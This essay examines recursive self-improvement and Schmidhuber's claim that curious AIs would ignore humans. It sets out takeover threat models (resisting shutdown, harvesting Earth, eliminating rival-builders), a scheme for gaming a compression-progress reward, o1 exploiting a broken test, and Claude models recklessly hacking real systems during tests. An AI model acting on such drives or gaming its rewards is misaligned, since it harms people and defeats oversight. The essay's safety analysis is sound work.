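In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported the main figure: Claude models were leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from zero in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. Claude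 also did large chunks of the work under close human direction in about 90% of research and development, so the two categories must overlap. The company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the time.

In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work, according to AP's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told AP that people had for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. By that loose definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Anthropic defines it more strictly as an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet."

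The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

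The doubling is a rough estimate. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The speedup came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia, which published an overview of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

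Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company would reach if AI plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, added that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is far from certain, because one doubling doesn't show that the next will come sooner, although METR found no obvious bottleneck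 that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Schmidhuber's stricter standard

In his September 2026 note, Schmidhuber defines true recursive self-improvement as a process that begins with a learning algorithm in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation. The algorithm has instructions for changing its own code in any computable way, and a surrounding framework keeps only the useful changes.

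The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors come fairly close to this for the code around the model. Python is a universal language, and benchmark tests take the place of the framework, though loosely, since the archive also keeps changes that lowered the score. But much of these agents' ability comes from the language model, and they can't change its weights or training algorithm. At Anthropic, both can change from one model to the next, but people still supervise the work. Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

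In the same note, Schmidhuber considers self-improvement in software practical now that computing is so cheap, but argues that "full" self-improvement needs hardware that improves itself in the physical world. This is a higher bar than the strict definition he gave Fridman in 2018, which covered only the learning algorithm. He told Schlak that robots able to operate the machines and tools people use could build more robots, and so start a "civilization of machines". The hardware requirement is reasonable as a point about ultimate limits, because software on a fixed set of chips must eventually run out of room to improve. It is much less relevant to how far software can get first, and METR's finding on computing power suggests that software progress can speed up a good deal by itself.

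Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, doubted in June 2026 that even the software side was close. He told Schlak that people still had to decide which part of the code an AI should improve. AI also wasn't good enough at judging its own results, and Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," he said. Self-improvement may stop after one round if the system can't tell whether its latest change is good.

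Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, was more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining, and compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade earlier. He gave about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years (by mid-2028) and 50% within five (by mid-2031). Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has a financial interest in the answer, though his two-year estimate is low.

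The experiments fit Yang's diagnosis quite well. The clearest successes are in programming, where automatic tests are plentiful, and Zhou's system stalled where the feedback carried little information. METR's doubling also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Schmidhuber seems to accept that the problem exists. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, traces it back to EURISKO, an early-1980s program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. EURISKO's user had to weed out the bad rules, as Schmidhuber had complained in 1987, and the survey describes reliable evaluation as a continuing challenge for modern agents. He differs from Yang mainly in expecting AI to overcome the problem. It is hard to say how much the problem will slow progress, because AI can speed up research a lot while people do the checking.

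### Curiosity and self-set problems

Research on AI curiosity revived just before the interview. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, with no reward except the error in their predictions of what would happen next. Many still scored well. One reason is that losing often sends a player back to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict, so losing earns little reward.

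They also put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. The agent could keep earning reward by pressing the button because it could never predict the next picture, and it took much longer to learn to get through the maze. This flaw had led Schmidhuber to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Burda's group tried a different fix in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their agent had to predict a fixed network's output for the current screen, so the right answer didn't depend on chance. It beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents had failed because rewards are rare.

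With language models, the emphasis shifted from exploring an environment to inventing problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model both set and solve small programming puzzles. A puzzle might give a program and an input and ask for the output, give a program and an output and ask for a possible input, or give examples and ask for the program. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The model earns a reward for solving puzzles, and a separate one for setting them:

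reward for setting a puzzle = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if every attempt fails

A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets nothing. This pushes the model towards problems at the edge of its ability, much as PowerPlay does, but without the ban on forgetting. The reward measures difficulty rather than progress, so in principle it has the television problem, because a puzzle with a random answer would stay hard and keep getting rewarded. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by allowing only programs that give the same output every time.

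Their model did better on average across coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected, though it had already learned from a great deal of human text. Its training changed its weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't do. But people wrote the learning algorithm and it stayed fixed, so this isn't meta-learning by Schmidhuber's strict definition.

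Self-improvement is harder when no computer can check the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model set mathematics problems for another and took the solver's most common answer as correct. The solver improved, but the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder. Yang's verification problem therefore applies to curious systems too. Recursive Superintelligence wants its AI to pose and solve its own research questions. Good checks are harder to find for these than for puzzles, and the company's founders have been guarded about how they intend to do it.

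### Theorem proving

Neural networks have advanced quickly in mathematics, where results can be checked unusually well. Schmidhuber told Fridman in 2018 that the best theorem provers were logic programs, which searched for proofs by applying hand-written rules. Neural networks have since taken over much of the search, while logic-based software checks the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check.

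Neural networks could help with one of the original Gödel machine's main obstacles, the blind search for a first proof, because they are far better at guessing where a proof might lie. But the machine also needs axioms about its environment and its own behaviour, and unlike the axioms behind a mathematical theorem, these are not already written down. For a modern agent, they would have to describe the behaviour of a language model with billions of weights.

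## The dispute over whether AIs would leave humans alone

Schmidhuber's case for "protection through lack of interest" has three premises:

1. Almost all the matter and energy that AIs could use is away from Earth.
2. Curious AIs lose interest in life and human civilisation once they understand them.
3. From then on, AIs find each other more interesting than people.

He concludes that people will be safe in the long run. But his argument also needs a premise he didn't state to Fridman, that AIs won't seriously harm things that don't interest them. Human behavior gives reason to doubt this. Builders who drain a marsh usually have nothing against the frogs they kill, and Schmidhuber had conceded a year earlier that humans wiped out many species by accident.

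### Earth's share of the sunlight

Schmidhuber is right that most resources are elsewhere, and sunlight gives a rough idea of how much. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d. Earth catches only what falls on a disc of its own radius, R. Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. Most of the rest hits nothing and leaves the solar system, so AIs would have to build collectors to use it.

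Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks humans would not be safe just because this share is so small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) compared it to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, then about $170 billion. That fraction is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. To spare Earth, an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap, giving up a little energy it could use for something else. It would do this only if it cared about something on Earth.

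If an AI did care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies use little energy. Each runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. These are fair criticisms of the analogy, but they don't affect Yudkowsky's main point that we can infer very little about what someone will spend money on from the fact that they have a vast fortune.

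Moving away from Earth would also not necessarily keep AIs out of people's way. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that an advanced civilisation would need mass for computing. The richest resource off Earth is therefore the Sun, which people need to survive.

### Harm without hostility

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would try to acquire more computing power to help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that AIs with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy and materials, because these would help them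 achieve almost any final goal.

In a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky compared this to travel. Someone going to Toronto and someone going to Tokyo both start with a ride to the airport, even if neither likes airports. He also argued that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. A robot whose only goal is a full cauldron can always slightly raise the probability that the cauldron is full, so it never has a reason to stop.

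Schmidhuber relies on the same reasoning when he forecasts that AIs will go into space because they need matter and energy. But that need would apply on Earth too. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, points out that an indifferent AI can take both Earth and the rest of the solar system, as long as harvesting Earth yields more energy than it uses. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival.

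Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's essay that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on helping animals, preserving landscapes and honouring gods they doubt exist. With so little at stake for the AI, even a very slight preference for or against keeping people alive could decide the matter. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

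Carl Shulman, who broadly agreed with him, replied to the point about rivals that several superintelligent guards for every human would still use only a tiny share of such a civilisation's resources.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully. An AI that slightly liked "something like humans" might also prefer an improved imitation of them. Christiano seems to be right about the resources an AI would give up by sparing humans, but nobody has good evidence about what AIs would prefer. His argument also supports Schmidhuber's view less than it first appears to, because it works only if AIs keep some slight interest in people, and Schmidhuber expects them to lose it.

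Trade could protect people even if AIs felt no affection for them. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. With trade, they need 25 and 45. The more productive country therefore saves only one hour, and if it could save more by seizing its neighbour's land, trade would not deter it. The weaker party may also earn too little to live on, as when cars arrived and horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

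Some participants in this debate put their hopes in alien civilisations, which might pay AIs for preserved humans or trust AIs more for having spared their makers. This hope is hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's guess that humanity is the first civilisation in its part of the universe. His guess is reasonable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that the observable universe contains no other intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark argued similarly in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* that if every power of ten for the distance to the nearest civilisation is equally likely, only a small part of the range is close enough that people would probably have noticed their neighbours.

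### Before the AIs leave

Schmidhuber's argument about the long run doesn't cover the period before AIs can reach resources in space. The first superhuman AIs will depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres on Earth, and these compete with people for land, water and electricity.

Schmidhuber answered this in *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2023), an interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, where he said there was "a tremendous bias towards good AI", meaning AI that is good for humans. The notes to a later episode mention commercial pressure for friendly AIs. The idea is that companies want to sell AIs, and customers want AIs that help them. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he also describes a near future centred on humans, but says that in the long run they can't keep up.

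Commercial pressure has made chatbots more polite and more useful, but it works only while customers can tell a good AI from one that merely seems good, and can still refuse it. It also favours AIs that keep working. Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider that a failure and build another. Likewise, if an AI became bored with people and left, its maker would replace it with one that stayed, so Earth would still have AIs even if some left.

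Schmidhuber also expects trillions of kinds of AI, with none in control. If one trillion kinds divided the Sun's output equally, Earth's share of sunlight would be negligible to them as a group but about 450 times what any one of them had. Even if only one kind in a million were willing to take Earth's share, there would be a million such kinds.

Competition would also make AIs less willing to accept delays. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. AIs as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but if one AI is racing another, those days could decide which of them gets most of the resources, so it may not stop to protect a river or a city. Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. Schmidhuber thinks a single dominant AI is unrealistic, so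 the future he expects is closer to the one that worries Christiano most.

A crowd of AIs could still help people if some of them wanted to protect humans and were strong enough to do it. Human societies restrain their members in roughly this way, through police and courts. But the AIs would need a reason to protect humans, and competition alone doesn't give them one.

### What a curious AI would do with people

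Schmidhuber's argument also depends on what curiosity would lead AIs to do. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he proposed compression progress, the number of bits a discovery saves, as a goal for AIs, and he expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky recalled in his 2016 talk that he proposed a better way to earn the reward during the question period. The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular string of digits with a secret key and later reveals the key.

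For example, the device could encrypt a string of a million 1s. The result looks like noise, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the 256-bit key, the AI can describe the whole string as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key". That description takes perhaps a few hundred bits, so the AI earns a reward of almost a million. The device can then repeat this with a new key. It has to choose the keys itself and keep them hidden until it reveals them, because an AI that already had them would save nothing.

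The formula counts bits saved, though a defender could rightly say that the AI learns nothing worthwhile, in the ordinary sense, after the first few rounds. Schmidhuber would have to add a rule about which savings count, and a capable AI might find a way round that rule too. Looks (2010) raised caveats about the same drive in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credited one to Rayhawk. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) still use the measure in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* to study how a system could predict which tasks or data will be worth its attention. A device that has reliably revealed its keys in the past would look promising by that standard too.

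If Yudkowsky is right, an AI with this goal might never be fascinated with life for long. It could turn to encryption devices almost at once, and it would seek matter and energy to build more of them.

Elon Musk was more optimistic about curiosity when he presented the plans of his company xAI in July 2023. He wanted a "maximally curious" AI and thought it would be good for people because he considered humanity "much more interesting than not". His argument depends on AIs staying interested in people, whereas Schmidhuber's depends on his expectation that they will lose interest.

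Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that biologists' great interest in fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies." He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and run the rest of its research in simulation. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn enough and move on. Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably give an AI the right kind of curiosity. A system rewarded for exploring might seek to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could achieve this by emptying the solar system.

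Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about truth-seeking in "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that valued truth above everything else would have better uses for the resources those humans consume.

Schmidhuber has since given a more hopeful account of the early period. According to the episode notes in Scarfe (2025), *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and so will want to protect life. The argument has some merit, since a biologist who has found the only surviving population of a rare animal has good reason not to destroy it before finishing the research. Human societies also keep producing new art,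 jokes and quarrels, so an AI might take a very long time to run out of things to learn from them.

But curiosity gives AIs a reason to preserve information, and a sufficiently detailed recording might provide as much of it as a living person. By Schmidhuber's own theory, curiosity also fades as understanding grows. After that, only the AIs' lack of interest would protect people, and Yudkowsky's sunlight argument applies to that situation. Schmidhuber could avoid this problem by proposing that AIs have a lasting concern for life that doesn't depend on curiosity, but that would be a different argument, and engineers would have to work out how to build in such a concern.

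### Evidence and opinion in 2026

No AI has yet been in a position to ignore humanity, so the evidence from current systems is indirect. The most relevant evidence comes from four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic between July and September 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

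In these small-scale cases, the models did harm while carrying out a task, without any hostility towards the systems' owners. Yudkowsky had pointed to a milder example in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model was given a broken security test and got the answer through a flaw in the test's set-up. The later incidents are more serious because they affected outsiders.

These incidents are still weak evidence about far stronger AIs. People had given the models a hacking task and told them that nothing was real, which is very different from an AI choosing to take resources from people it knows exist. We also can't infer from four disclosed failures how often models behave well in similar conditions. It is mildly reassuring that these models didn't conceal their actions, but a much more capable one might have more reason to do so and be better at it. The incidents do undermine the assumption that an AI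 with no interest in harming people will therefore avoid harming them.

Plans for data centres in orbit are even less relevant to the dispute. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. Such plans support the modest claim that sunlight in space is worth having, but people choose the orbits, build the chips on Earth and pay for the launches. A satellite that runs chatbots for customers on the ground is not evidence of whether AIs would go into space for purposes of their own.

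Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the danger comes from the goals people give AIs. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that the "main concern" of today's systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He fears that an AI could derive subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people, even if nobody involved has bad intentions. Omohundro made the same argument, which doesn't depend on whether AIs find people interesting. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI.

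Schmidhuber is dismissive of such appeals. In the 2023 interview he said that some of the people who write open letters about AI are just seeking attention, and that he worried much more about nuclear weapons, which can wipe out civilisation within two hours without any AI. That is a good reason to worry about nuclear weapons, but it doesn't make AI any safer.

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher who now works at the French institute Inria, rejects the assumption that Hinton and Schmidhuber share. In an October interview with Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks that its dominating public debate harms young people and the development of technology. If he is right, asking what superintelligent AIs would do with the Sun is pointless.

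Much of what Jordan says in the interview, though, is about the people who worry. He describes young employees of AI companies who are naive, have never built real products and enjoy the attention they get when they resign. That may be true of some of them, but it hardly describes Hinton, and it has no bearing on whether an indifferent AI would spare Earth. Jordan's scepticism about the technology has also become harder to maintain since AI began producing hundreds of research papers in mathematics. Success in mathematics doesn't prove that AIs will outdo people at everything, but it does make the question a practical one that shouldn't be left to novelists.
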